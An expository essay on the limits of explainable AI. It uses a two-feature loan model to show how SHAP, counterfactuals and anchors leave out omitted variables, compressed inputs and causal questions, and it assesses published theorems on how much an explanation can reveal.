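# Why a prediction made from few inputs still cannot be fully explained

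## What a full explanation of a prediction would include

A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that a computer program has fitted to past examples. A bank, for instance, can give the program records of earlier borrowers and whether each one repaid, and the program searches for a rule that links the two. Each quantity the model receives, such as age or income, is called a feature, or input, and the number the model returns is the prediction. Banks and courts use such models for decisions about people, and many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read. Explainable AI is the research field that studies why a model returned a particular answer.

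A model with very few inputs avoids this problem in one respect. Suppose a loan model uses two yes-or-no features, a steady job (J) and existing debt (D), to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the model can distinguish only four kinds of applicant.

| Steady job (J) | Existing debt (D) | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
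| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Anyone can memorise this model in a minute, but whether they can then explain the 0.90 in the second row depends on what "explain" means.

### The four questions

A full explanation would cover what the rule is, how the model computes it, why the bank chose this model, and why the outcome happens in the world.

Most of this division comes from cognitive science. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes David Marr's levels of analysis, devised for the study of vision, and applies them to a loan-risk system much like the one above. A what-question asks for the function that turns inputs into outputs. A how-question asks for the intermediate steps and, one level further down, the hardware that carries them out. A why-question asks which regularity in the environment the function tracks. A bank teller mostly needs the what, a software engineer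 who has to repair the system needs the how, and applicants and regulators usually want the why. The question about the choice of model comes from a law-review article, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, in which Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that anyone who wants to know why a model's rules are what they are has to look at how the model was developed as well as at the model itself.

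The table fully answers the first question, because a rule is the mapping from every possible input to the model's output, and the table gives that output for all four possible applicants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, make the general point that a simple model is its own best explanation, which is right as an answer to the first question.

The model could arrive at the four numbers in several ways. The program might store them and look up the one it needs, or it might calculate 0.60 + 0.30J − 0.10D − 0.20JD, which gives the same four outputs. A small neural network, a model built from layers of simple connected units, could also reproduce them. *Solving the Black Box Problem* raises the possibility that a loan-risk system sorts applicants internally into learned categories, something like "foolhardy" or "persevering", before it produces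 a score. Nobody could detect this sorting from the outputs alone. The method matters to an engineer who wants to change the second row, because she can edit a single entry if the program looks the numbers up, but if it uses the formula, changing the 0.30 also changes the fourth row.

The table also doesn't show why the bank chose this model, though an equally accurate one might have given the same applicant 0.80. Selbst and Barocas point out that parts of development leave no trace in the finished product, such as the options the developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. The textbook chapter *Explainability* describes a real scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses three features (age at release, number of prior arrests, and any prior arrest for a misdemeanour) and is about as accurate as commercial tools. A judge can work out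 any score by hand and see that the scorecard treats people differently on either side of certain ages, including 24 and 40, but can't see why the cutoffs are at those ages. Finding out might require studying the learning algorithm and the data.

Finally, a full explanation would include what causes applicants to repay or fail to repay. If 0.90 is an accurate estimate, about ten in every hundred applicants with a steady job and no debt will fail to repay, but all hundred are in the same row of the table. The ten differ from the ninety in some unmeasured variable, which is something that affects the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. It might be an illness or a relative who steps in with money. The gap between 0.60 and 0.90 also doesn't show that a job causes repayment, since people with steady jobs may also have more savings.

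*Solving the Black Box Problem* sets a less demanding standard for its own why-question, which can be answered by citing a correlation in the environment. The table does not meet that standard either, because four outputs contain no evidence about actual borrowers. The paper retells a well-known but probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. It classified the pictures correctly, but the friendly tanks had all been in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting by weather. A complete list of its inputs and outputs on those photographs would have shown no errors.

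So the table can rule out some answers to the last three questions, such as a proposed mechanism that outputs 0.70 for any applicant, but it does not contain the correct answers.

### Explaining one applicant's score

Many explanation methods focus on a single prediction, on the assumption that one case is easier to explain than a whole model. The example here is the applicant with a steady job and no debt (J=1, D=0).

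An attribution gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the base value, the average output when nothing about the applicant is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. A feature's effect can depend on when it is revealed, so SHAP averages that effect over every possible order.

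Suppose all four rows are equally likely, so the base value is 0.65. If we learn about the job first, the expected output rises to 0.75, the average of the two rows with J=1. Learning that there is no debt then raises it to 0.90. Learning about the debt first reverses the two steps.

| Order | Share of J | Share of D |
|---|---|---|
| Job first, then debt | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Debt first, then job | 0.15 | 0.10 |
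| Average (SHAP) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With M features, the average runs over every subset S of the other features. The change a feature makes on joining S has weight |S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!, so with two features each weight is one half. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given way of representing an absent feature, this is the only additive attribution in which the shares add up correctly, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

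The two equal shares leave something out. In the table, a steady job adds 0.30 for an applicant without debt and only 0.10 for an applicant with debt. This is an interaction, the case in which one feature's effect depends on the value of another, and 0.125 matches neither figure. (Models with different rules can even produce identical attributions.)

The shares also depend on choices that the model does not determine. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. One choice is what to compare the applicant with. If the comparison is with a single reference applicant who has no job and no debt, rather than with the average, the job gets a share of 0.30 and the absence of debt gets nothing. If the reference applicant has a job and a debt, the absence of debt gets the whole 0.30.

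A second choice is how to handle correlated features. One version of SHAP fills in an unrevealed feature from the whole population, and another fills it in only from people who resemble the applicant in the features already revealed. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent, as they are when all four rows are equally likely. Suppose instead that half of all applicants have a job and no debt, a quarter have neither, a quarter have debt and no job, and nobody has both. The first version then gives the job 0.125 and the absence of debt 0.05, while the second gives them 0.1375 and 0.0375. The model is the same throughout, and the first version uses its output for applicants with both a job and debt, even though this population has none.

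A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have produced a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed the idea as a way to inform people about automated decisions, gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. To apply this to the table, suppose the bank approves every applicant who scores at least 0.70. Only the applicant with a job and no debt is approved. If she had no job, or if she had a job and a debt, she would have scored 0.60 and been refused. Each of these counterfactuals changes one feature, and neither is a better explanation than the other. The article recommends offering several diverse counterfactuals in such cases. It also states that the method requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world. Counterfactuals are therefore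 easy to produce, but they describe the model's behaviour and don't show whether a job helps anyone repay.

The third kind of explanation is the anchor, an if-then condition on the features under which the model's decision stays the same, always or with a stated frequency. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) judges a condition by its precision and coverage. Precision is the fraction of cases meeting the condition in which the decision stays the same, and the paper's examples require at least 0.95. Coverage is the fraction of all cases that meet the condition. For the approved applicant, "has a steady job" is not enough, because only one of the two rows with a job leads to approval, so the precision is 0.5. The anchor has to be "has a steady job and no debt", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of one quarter but only repeats the applicant's row.

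If the bank lowers its threshold to 0.55, the explanations change even though the model stays the same. "Has a steady job" and "has no debt" are now each an anchor alone, with a coverage of one half. The only counterfactual left is the applicant who differs in both features.

All these explanations are derived only from the four rows, how common each row is, and the bank's threshold or a reference applicant, so they cannot describe the mechanism inside the model. Some researchers consider this a virtue in attributions. Sarpong and Commey list it among the formal requirements as implementation invariance, which means that two models with the same outputs for every input must receive the same attributions, even if they work differently inside. Leaving out the mechanism does not matter to an applicant who wants to know what moved her score, but it means these explanations cannot tell an engineer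 how the model works.

### What "completeness" means

Several attribution methods have a property that their designers call completeness, a term that is easily misunderstood. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the integrated gradients method, defines it as the requirement that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input in question and the output for a baseline input. Lundberg and Lee call the corresponding property of SHAP local accuracy. In the loan case, it means that 0.65 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.90.

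Checking the sum is a weak test. Shares of 0.25 for the job and zero for the absence of debt would also pass, as would shares of 5.25 and −5. SHAP's other requirements rule these out. Additive completeness guarantees that the whole difference from the average is assigned, but not that the explanation leaves nothing out.

Other authors use "complete" in a sense much closer to its everyday meaning. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. The SHAP shares do rather badly by that standard. A reader who took 0.125 as the fixed value of each feature, and reversed both signs for an applicant with a debt and no job, would expect a score of 0.40, but the model returns 0.50. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations*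 (2020) similarly distinguishes a sound explanation, which agrees with how the model works, from a complete one, which covers the whole model. An anchor that covers only a quarter of the cases can therefore be perfectly sound without being complete.

Gilpin and colleagues add that a self-contained program can always be explained completely by publishing every operation and parameter. For the loan model, this would answer the first two questions, at least for a reader able to follow the operations. It would not explain why the bank preferred this model to another or why some borrowers default, because completeness in any of these senses concerns only the model. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) lists the neglect of completeness as a limitation of existing evaluations, which gave users no way to check whether they had received the full explanation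 or whether a better one existed.

### Few measurements and compressed measurements

A model may have few inputs because its builders measured only a few things, or because they measured many things and then compressed them into a few numbers.

The loan table has both limits. Nobody recorded the applicant's health, so searching the bank's files won't recover it. The "steady job" entry probably began as more detailed information, such as an employer, a salary and a starting date, which somebody reduced to a yes or a no. An applicant with twenty years in one post and an applicant who has just passed a probation period both become J=1, so the model cannot capture any difference in how reliably they repay.

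A FICO credit score summarizes a person's credit history in one number. Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for an ensemble of 400 decision trees that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. According to one anchor, a FICO score of 649 or less leads the model to predict a bad loan. The anchor describes the model accurately, but a borrower who reads it still does not know whether missed payments, heavy borrowing or a short history lowered the score.

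When an input compresses more detailed data, the lender can go back to that data to explain the score or build a finer model. An unmeasured variable requires new data, and for some variables, such as whether the borrower will fall ill next year, that data can't be collected at the time of the decision.

### How surveys frame the problem

Surveys of explainable AI mostly discuss the opposite difficulty, that models are too complex to follow. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) compares types of model by how transparent they are, and lists "too many variables" and too many interactions among the things that make even simple types hard to follow. Gilpin and colleagues start from an image classifier with about 50 million parameters, which performs some ten billion operations on a single picture, and they treat reducing that complexity as the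 fundamental problem. Selbst and Barocas observe that people can plot a model of two variables on paper but cannot visualise one with more than three. On all these accounts, having fewer inputs makes a model easier to explain, which is true when the question is what the model's rule is.

Saeed and Omlin's *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) provides a broader check because it is a survey of surveys. It collects the open challenges named in 58 papers and sorts them under about forty headings. These include causal explanations, communicating uncertainty and communicating data quality, which all touch on what a model's inputs omit, but no heading is for models with too few inputs. The more recent survey by Sarpong and Commey does not list this problem either. The failures it discusses, such as sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods, come from the mathematics of attribution. Because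 that survey covers only attribution, its omission is less telling than Saeed and Omlin's.

The problem has no standard name in this literature. Its parts appear in separate discussions of coarse inputs, missing variables and non-unique explanations, and the last is the easiest to find. The chapter *Explainability* notes that several partial explanations of one prediction can all be correct while conveying different information. The disagreement can be large. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order.

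Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of why they hold. Using few inputs removes the first problem but can leave the second. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to a person based on the fruit that person most often eats at breakfast. Anyone can read that rule, which has a single input, but there is no apparent reason why it should work.

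## Theory: what the inputs leave out

No attribution, counterfactual or anchor can pick out the ten or so in every hundred applicants with a steady job and no debt who will fail to repay. These methods use nothing about an applicant except her features, so two applicants with the same features get the same explanation. The ten who default receive exactly the same SHAP shares as the ninety who repay. (A method that relies on random sampling may print two slightly different explanations, but the difference comes from the sampling and has nothing to do with the applicants.)

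The argument holds for any model and any method that uses only the features. Adding features makes exact matches rarer, so the argument applies to fewer pairs of people, but how much this helps depends on what the added features measure.

### How much an unmeasured variable can account for

Let Y be 1 if an applicant repays and 0 if she does not, let x stand for her features, and let U be an unmeasured variable. The variance of Y is its average squared distance from its mean. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the applicants who score 0.90. A standard identity splits this variance in two:

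Var(Y | x) = Var(E[Y | x, U] | x) + E[Var(Y | x, U) | x]

The first term, the part due to U, measures how much the probability of repayment differs between people with the same features but different values of U. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains for a lender who also knows U.

Suppose U is whether the applicant has savings. Eighty of the hundred applicants have savings and are certain to repay, while the other twenty have none and repay with probability 0.5.

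| Group | Share of applicants | Probability of repayment | Squared distance from 0.90 | Variance within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No savings | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average | | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Savings explain 0.04 of the 0.09 variance in repayment, and the other 0.05 remains unexplained. The model's score of 0.90 is correct, because 90% of these applicants repay, but neither group repays at that rate. All the defaults come from the twenty applicants without savings. An applicant who asks why she scored 0.90 will be told about her job and her lack of debt. That explanation is true, but it doesn't show whether she is in the group with savings.

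The bank can't tell from its records how much of the 0.09 is due to U, so it can't tell how much an explanation based on the features alone leaves out. If ninety applicants were certain to repay and ten were certain to default, U would account for all of the 0.09. If all hundred had the same 90% chance of repaying, U would account for none of it. The bank could see ninety repayments and ten defaults in either case, because each borrower repays or defaults only once.

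### Compressed inputs

Compression can also give different people identical inputs. Suppose a bank counts an applicant's missed payments in each of the last two years but gives the model only the total. The records (3, 1) and (1, 3) both become 4, and an explanation based on the total cannot show which year was worse. If applicants with (3, 1) default 20% of the time, applicants with (1, 3) default 10% of the time, and the two records are equally common, the correct prediction for the two groups together is 15%. The order of the two counts then has the same role as U, except that the bank already has it on file.

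Hospitals use a real score of this kind, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, to decide whether to admit a patient with bleeding in the stomach or gut. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes how the score sorts measurements such as blood urea and blood pressure into a few bands, then adds up the points from eight features, with the patient's sex affecting how haemoglobin is banded. The total runs from 0 to 23. According to *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), the nine inputs allow more than 5,000 combinations, so on average over 200 combinations share each total, and the banding has already discarded the exact measurements.

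Principal component analysis replaces a set of correlated measurements with a few weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the variance as possible. For example, two measurements a and b, each expressed as a difference from its average, might be replaced by the single component z = 0.6a + 0.8b. A person with (a, b) = (5, 0) and a person with (0, 3.75) then both have z = 3. If an analyst keeps k components from d measurements, a person's measurements can change in d − k independent directions without changing any component. A learned embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, an image or a long record, can lose information in the same way. A long embedding may keep every input distinct, but if it gives some inputs the same list of numbers, there is usually no simple formula for identifying them.

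An analyst can explain a prediction in terms of the original variables when they still have the person's original measurements and the exact compression formula. If z = 0.6a + 0.8b, a score of 2z equals 1.2a + 1.6b, so for the person with a = 5 and b = 0, all six points come from a. The same substitution works for an embedding if the analyst can run the network that produced it. A bank that buys a finished score from a supplier usually has neither the measurements nor the formula.

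The original measurements generally can't be recovered from z alone. The usual reconstruction multiplies z by the weights and gives (1.8, 2.4), which makes b the larger measurement for a person whose b was exactly average. Working backwards is safe only if a single set of measurements fits the compressed value, either because the analyst has kept all the components or because other facts exclude the alternatives. For example, a total of 4 has to mean (2, 2) if nobody can miss more than two payments a year. Even then, working backwards explains only the score. The model gives the same weight to a missed payment in either year, so tracing its output back to the two years won't show whether missed payments in each are equally bad signs.

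### How a missing variable can reverse a coefficient

An unmeasured variable can also distort the role of the features that the model does receive. Consider four borrowers.

| Debt in thousands (X) | Owns a home (U) | Payments on time out of 12 (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 |

These numbers follow the rule Y = 10 − X + 4U, where Y is the number of payments made on time, X is debt in thousands, and U is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. Among homeowners and non-homeowners alike, each extra thousand of debt goes with one fewer payment on time. But the best-fitting straight line through debt and payments alone rises by 0.6 payments per thousand, because homeowners owe more and make more payments on time.

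The general formula applies when Y = α + βX + γU + noise and the noise is uncorrelated with X. A model that receives only X then learns the coefficient

b = β + γδ, where δ = Cov(X, U)/Var(X)

Taking the covariance of both sides with X and dividing by Var(X) gives b = β + γδ. In the example, β is −1, γ is 4 and δ is 0.4, so b = −1 + 1.6 = 0.6. The sign of b differs from that of β whenever γδ has the opposite sign to β and is larger in magnitude. With several features in the model, each coefficient shifts by γ times that feature's coefficient in a regression of U on all the features.

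No other straight line predicts these payments better from debt alone, so the figure of 0.6 is not a fitting error. An attribution that gives high debt a positive share is faithful, meaning it agrees with what the model does. The best-known real case of a feature with a misleading sign is a pneumonia model that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

If X and U are uncorrelated, δ is zero and the coefficient on X is correct. *Auditing for Human Expertise* gives an example where Y = X + U + noise, with all three terms independent. A model fitted only on X estimates its effect correctly but still misses everything that U contributes. A sensible-looking coefficient is therefore no evidence that the inputs are complete. Nobody can calculate γ or δ without data on U.

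### Reference classes and Salmon's rule

Long before machine learning, philosophers raised this problem when they asked what the probability of a single event means. People usually estimate the chance that one person will repay from how often similar people repaid. But a person belongs to many groups with different repayment rates, and choosing which one to use is known as the reference class problem. The applicant with a job and no debt, for example, belongs to a group that repays 90% of the time (everyone in her row). She also belongs to a group that repays 75% of the time (everyone with a job), if the four kinds of applicant are equally common. If she has no savings, she belongs to a third group, which repays half the time.

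Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use a well-known example about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout, so the chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. (In fact these counts settle the matter. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one person must be in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven or more payers the puzzle works as intended.)

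Opinions differ on how serious the reference class problem is. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including probability as a degree of belief. Stern's *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reports that valid medical risk models can give the same patient very different risks, and shows that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as constructed and concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On that view, there is no true individual risk that the score of 0.90 could miss, but half of the applicants without savings still default.

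Roth and Tolbert take a middle position. When two models disagree about many people, those people form a reference class, and their outcomes can show that at least one of the models is wrong. A lender can use those outcomes to improve its models, but they do not settle the right probability for one applicant. Checking that 90% of the people who score 0.90 repay does not settle it either. As *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out, a lender who knew the right class for each person could look up that class's repayment rate and would not need the check.

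In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), the philosopher Wesley Salmon based a theory of explanation on the choice of class. He calls a class homogeneous for an outcome if nobody could divide it, even in principle, into parts with different rates of that outcome without already knowing how each case turned out. In his theory, explaining an event means placing it in the broadest homogeneous class that contains it. Choosing the broadest class leaves out irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because the pregnancy rate is the same for men who don't take them.

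The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists three parts of a full explanation on this account: the rate in the original class, a division of that class into homogeneous parts, with the rate in each, and the part to which the case belongs. The loan model could supply the first for the applicants in the 0.90 row, but not the other two. Salmon also measures how far a class falls short of homogeneity, on a scale from 0 to 1, as four times the variance of the rates in its homogeneous parts. If savings are the only further relevant factor, the row scores 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. It would score 0.36 if some variable completely separated those who repay from those who default.

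By this standard, a few inputs can be enough for a full explanation. Salmon's example is a uranium atom that decays in a given minute. Physicists know of no other fact that distinguishes the atoms that decay in that minute from the rest, so a single input, the isotope, explains the decay as fully as anything can. Loan applicants are different because there is strong reason to expect that further facts about them matter. Salmon calls a class epistemically homogeneous when people suspect that it could be divided but don't know how, and practically homogeneous when they know how but the measurement is too much trouble.

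On Salmon's account, the same facts explain opposite outcomes. If borrowers with a job, no debt and no savings repay half the time, those facts explain a default and a repayment equally well. Salmon accepted this, though many readers find it hard to believe. Lehman (1972), in an article also called *Statistical Explanation*, objects that scientific explanations cannot in general satisfy the demand for homogeneity. If he is right, the demand is too strict as a test of whether something counts as an explanation, but we can still use it to identify what a given explanation lacks.

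### The argument from a coarse view of the world

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to explanation software in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They focus on legal duties to explain decisions and on cases where the two sides have opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused.

Their first argument is that an algorithm works from a coarse and incomplete description of the world. The explanation method has access only to the features, the training outcomes and the learned function. It can report only geometry, such as how far an input lies from the point where the decision changes, how steeply the output rises there, or which change to a feature would reverse the decision. They imagine a model that predicts a disease from age, blood pressure and similar data. The explanation may attribute the disease to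 age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. They add that this can happen even when everyone involved wants the truth.

By the omitted-variable formula, if a model leaves out smoking and older patients in the data are more likely to smoke, the estimated effect of age includes part of the effect of smoking. Adding one column for smoking would help more than adding fifty columns unrelated to it. Bordt and colleagues discuss models with dozens or hundreds of features, so their argument is not specifically about models with few inputs.

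Bordt and colleagues' second argument is that a decision generally has no single true reason, even when we consider only the information the algorithm uses. They consider this a problem particularly for complicated functions. The loan model has the same problem, since its SHAP shares change with the choice of reference applicant, but it matters less there because anyone who dislikes that choice can ignore the shares and read the four rows.

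### Cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

When experts and an algorithm judge the same cases, researchers can use the experts' judgements to test whether the algorithm's inputs leave out something relevant. *Auditing for Human Expertise* does this with 3,617 patients who arrived at three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. For each patient, it compares the emergency doctor's decision to admit or discharge with whether the patient then had a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

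The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, then counts how errors would change if the two patients' decisions were swapped. If doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine inputs, swapping should remove errors about as often as it adds them. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in 2. The other 956 pairs are uninformative because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A result this lopsided would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The doctors evidently had relevant information that no model restricted to these inputs could use. For example, a doctor can ask whether a patient takes blood-thinning drugs, which the score does not include.

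Yet overall, the doctors' decisions were correct for 55% of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 was correct for 79%. The rule would have sent home about a quarter of the patients who had bad outcomes, while the doctors sent home only about 1% of them. A predictor can therefore be more accurate than an expert and still lack something the expert knows. The test assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, but a patient at home can't have an urgent hospital procedure unless she comes back. The hospitals' records of readmissions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

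Exact matches soon run out. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, the nine inputs divide 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of which contain only a handful of people. The paper therefore uses a looser idea, algorithmic indistinguishability. A set S of inputs is α-indistinguishable for a class of models F if every model f in F satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Within the set S, no model's output is more than weakly related to the outcome. If all the inputs in S are identical, every model's output is constant there, so its covariance with the outcome is zero. The paper uses small decision trees as its class of models and sorts the patients into seven such sets, within which the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes. The decisions therefore contained information missing from the models' predictions, but adding them lowered the average squared error only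 from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proves a minimum for how much an expert's judgement Ŷ can improve predictions. Within an α-indistinguishable set, the best straight-line prediction from Ŷ has a squared error at least 4Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α below that of any model in the class. If a loan officer knows which applicants in the 0.90 row have savings and predicts repayment only for them, the covariance is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.08. With α = 0, the theorem then guarantees an improvement of at least 0.0256. The actual improvement is 0.04, which equals the part of the variance due to savings.

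The same paper shows that an expert's advantage does not always come from having inputs that the algorithm lacks. It compares eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. On 148 of the images, all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients in that group, but they also missed some real cases. They had only the X-rays, so the information was in the images and the algorithms had failed to use it. A better model could fix that, but it still could not use a drug history missing from its inputs.

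### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that the methods are meant to explain the model, not the world. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines its target as a function f, the model whose predictions a user wants to explain. Its framework allows an explanation to mention facts outside the features, but the model's output still depends only on the features. By this standard, leaving out an applicant's savings is not a fault, because the model did not use them.

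This is right about faithfulness. The SHAP share of 0.125 for a steady job is still accurate even though some applicants have savings. An engineer can check that the program applies the intended rule without knowing why people default.

The reply works less well when people act on the explanation. Bordt and colleagues note that people want explanations partly to contest decisions or to do better next time. An action a person can take to change a decision about them is called recourse. Suppose a lender used the debt model above and told a refused borrower, truthfully, that more debt would raise her score. If she borrowed another thousand, the model would predict 0.6 more on-time payments, but she would actually make one fewer if debt causes missed payments. The explanation would be faithful to the model, but following it would leave both her and the lender worse off.

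Some questions about the model are also questions about the world. If asked why debt has a positive coefficient, a developer can answer that borrowers with more debt paid on time more often in the training data. They did so because of home ownership, which is not in the data. The defence therefore covers "the model gave you 0.90 because you have a job and no debt", but not "you are likely to repay because you have a job and no debt", which is a claim about the applicant.

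## Theorems on how much an explanation can reveal about a model

Even someone who wants to understand only the model's behavior, and not the world, may learn little from an explanation. Researchers have tried to prove how little in several papers since 2022. Only some of their proofs depend on the number of inputs.

### Explanations simpler than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second, simpler model g that stands in for the original model f. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. According to the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

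The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. Dropping the last term from the loan formula, 0.60 + 0.30J − 0.10D − 0.20JD, gives a shorter rule that is right for three of the four kinds of applicant but assigns those with both a job and a debt 0.80 instead of 0.60. The theorem guarantees that a much simpler rule is wrong in at least one case, but it doesn't show how large the errors are or how many people they affect. It holds for any number of inputs. The measure K is also unreliable for a model as small as the loan table, because changing the programming language can change K by up to a constant, which can exceed the length of the whole table.

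The number of inputs enters when Rao turns to functions of limited steepness. A function is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

so its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Suppose there are d inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and the explanation has to stay within δ of the model everywhere. The theorem puts the complexity needed at no more than the order of (L/δ)^d log(L/δ) bits. To prove it, Rao cuts each input's range into m steps, which makes m^d cells, and stores the model's output at the centre of each cell. No point is farther than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the stored value is wrong by at most L√d/(2m). With 10 steps per input, two inputs give 100 cells and ten inputs give 10 billion.

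The larger grid is also less accurate. If L is 1, the error can reach 0.07 with two inputs and 0.16 with ten. Reducing the ten-input error to 0.07 takes 23 steps per input, or about 41 trillion cells. Rao's formula omits the factor that causes this increase in error, although that factor grows with d.

This proof shows that a grid is enough, but not that an explanation has to be that large. A model that simply adds up ten features, for example, fits on one line. Rao's second theorem, which is meant to show that the growth is unavoidable, is false. It states that an explanation of k bits must have an error of at least the order of L/2^(k/d), but a model that gives everyone the same output is L-Lipschitz for every L, and a very short program reproduces it exactly. The proof mistakenly treats the most that the output can change as an amount by which it must change. Even if the bound were true,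 it would require only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, which doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs. When L/δ is 10, that is about 7 bits for two inputs and 33 for ten.

A different argument does show that, for the hardest functions, the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If every cell of the grid with 10 steps per input contains a bump of slope L and height L/20, pointing up or down, two inputs give 2^100 possible functions. No explanation with an error below L/20 can fit more than one of them. Fewer than 2^100 programs are shorter than 100 bits, so at least one of these functions needs an explanation of 100 bits or more. With ten inputs, at least one needs 10 billion bits or more. Rao is therefore right about the worst case, but a particular model with ten inputs may be far simpler.

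Rao also argues that random yes-or-no functions are unexplainable. For a function of n yes-or-no inputs, any explanation shorter than about 2^n − n bits would almost always be wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations. The proof works only up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits. The full claim is false, because with 20 inputs, a program could store 60% of the roughly one million outputs, give the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong at most 20% of the time. With two inputs, a random function takes only four bits to write down in full.

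### Explanations that leave nothing out

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, set a stricter standard. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to each possible output. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Because interpretability is hard to define, they use shortness instead, reasoning that nobody can take in an extremely long explanation.

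For an input x and the correct output y, the central inequality is

−log Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output, and ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model. A faithful explanation can help compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can reconstruct y from a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits, because likely outputs can have short codes. Together, the explanation and code form a program for y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest one. The term 2 log(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. Averaging over inputs and outputs gives the theorem.

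The first condition, a "complex environment", means that C(y | x) is large on average, which can be true even with few inputs. Suppose a model has a single yes-or-no input, and the correct response to each value is a patternless string of a million bits. If the model always returns the right string, −log Q = 0, so a completely faithful explanation of it must be about a million bits long. A loan, by contrast, ends in repayment or default, and a tiny program can print either word. C(y | x) is therefore small whether the bank records two features or two thousand, and the inequality rules out almost nothing. A simple relation between input and output also removes the conflict, as in Suzuki and Wang's example of a task where the correct output is a copy of the input.

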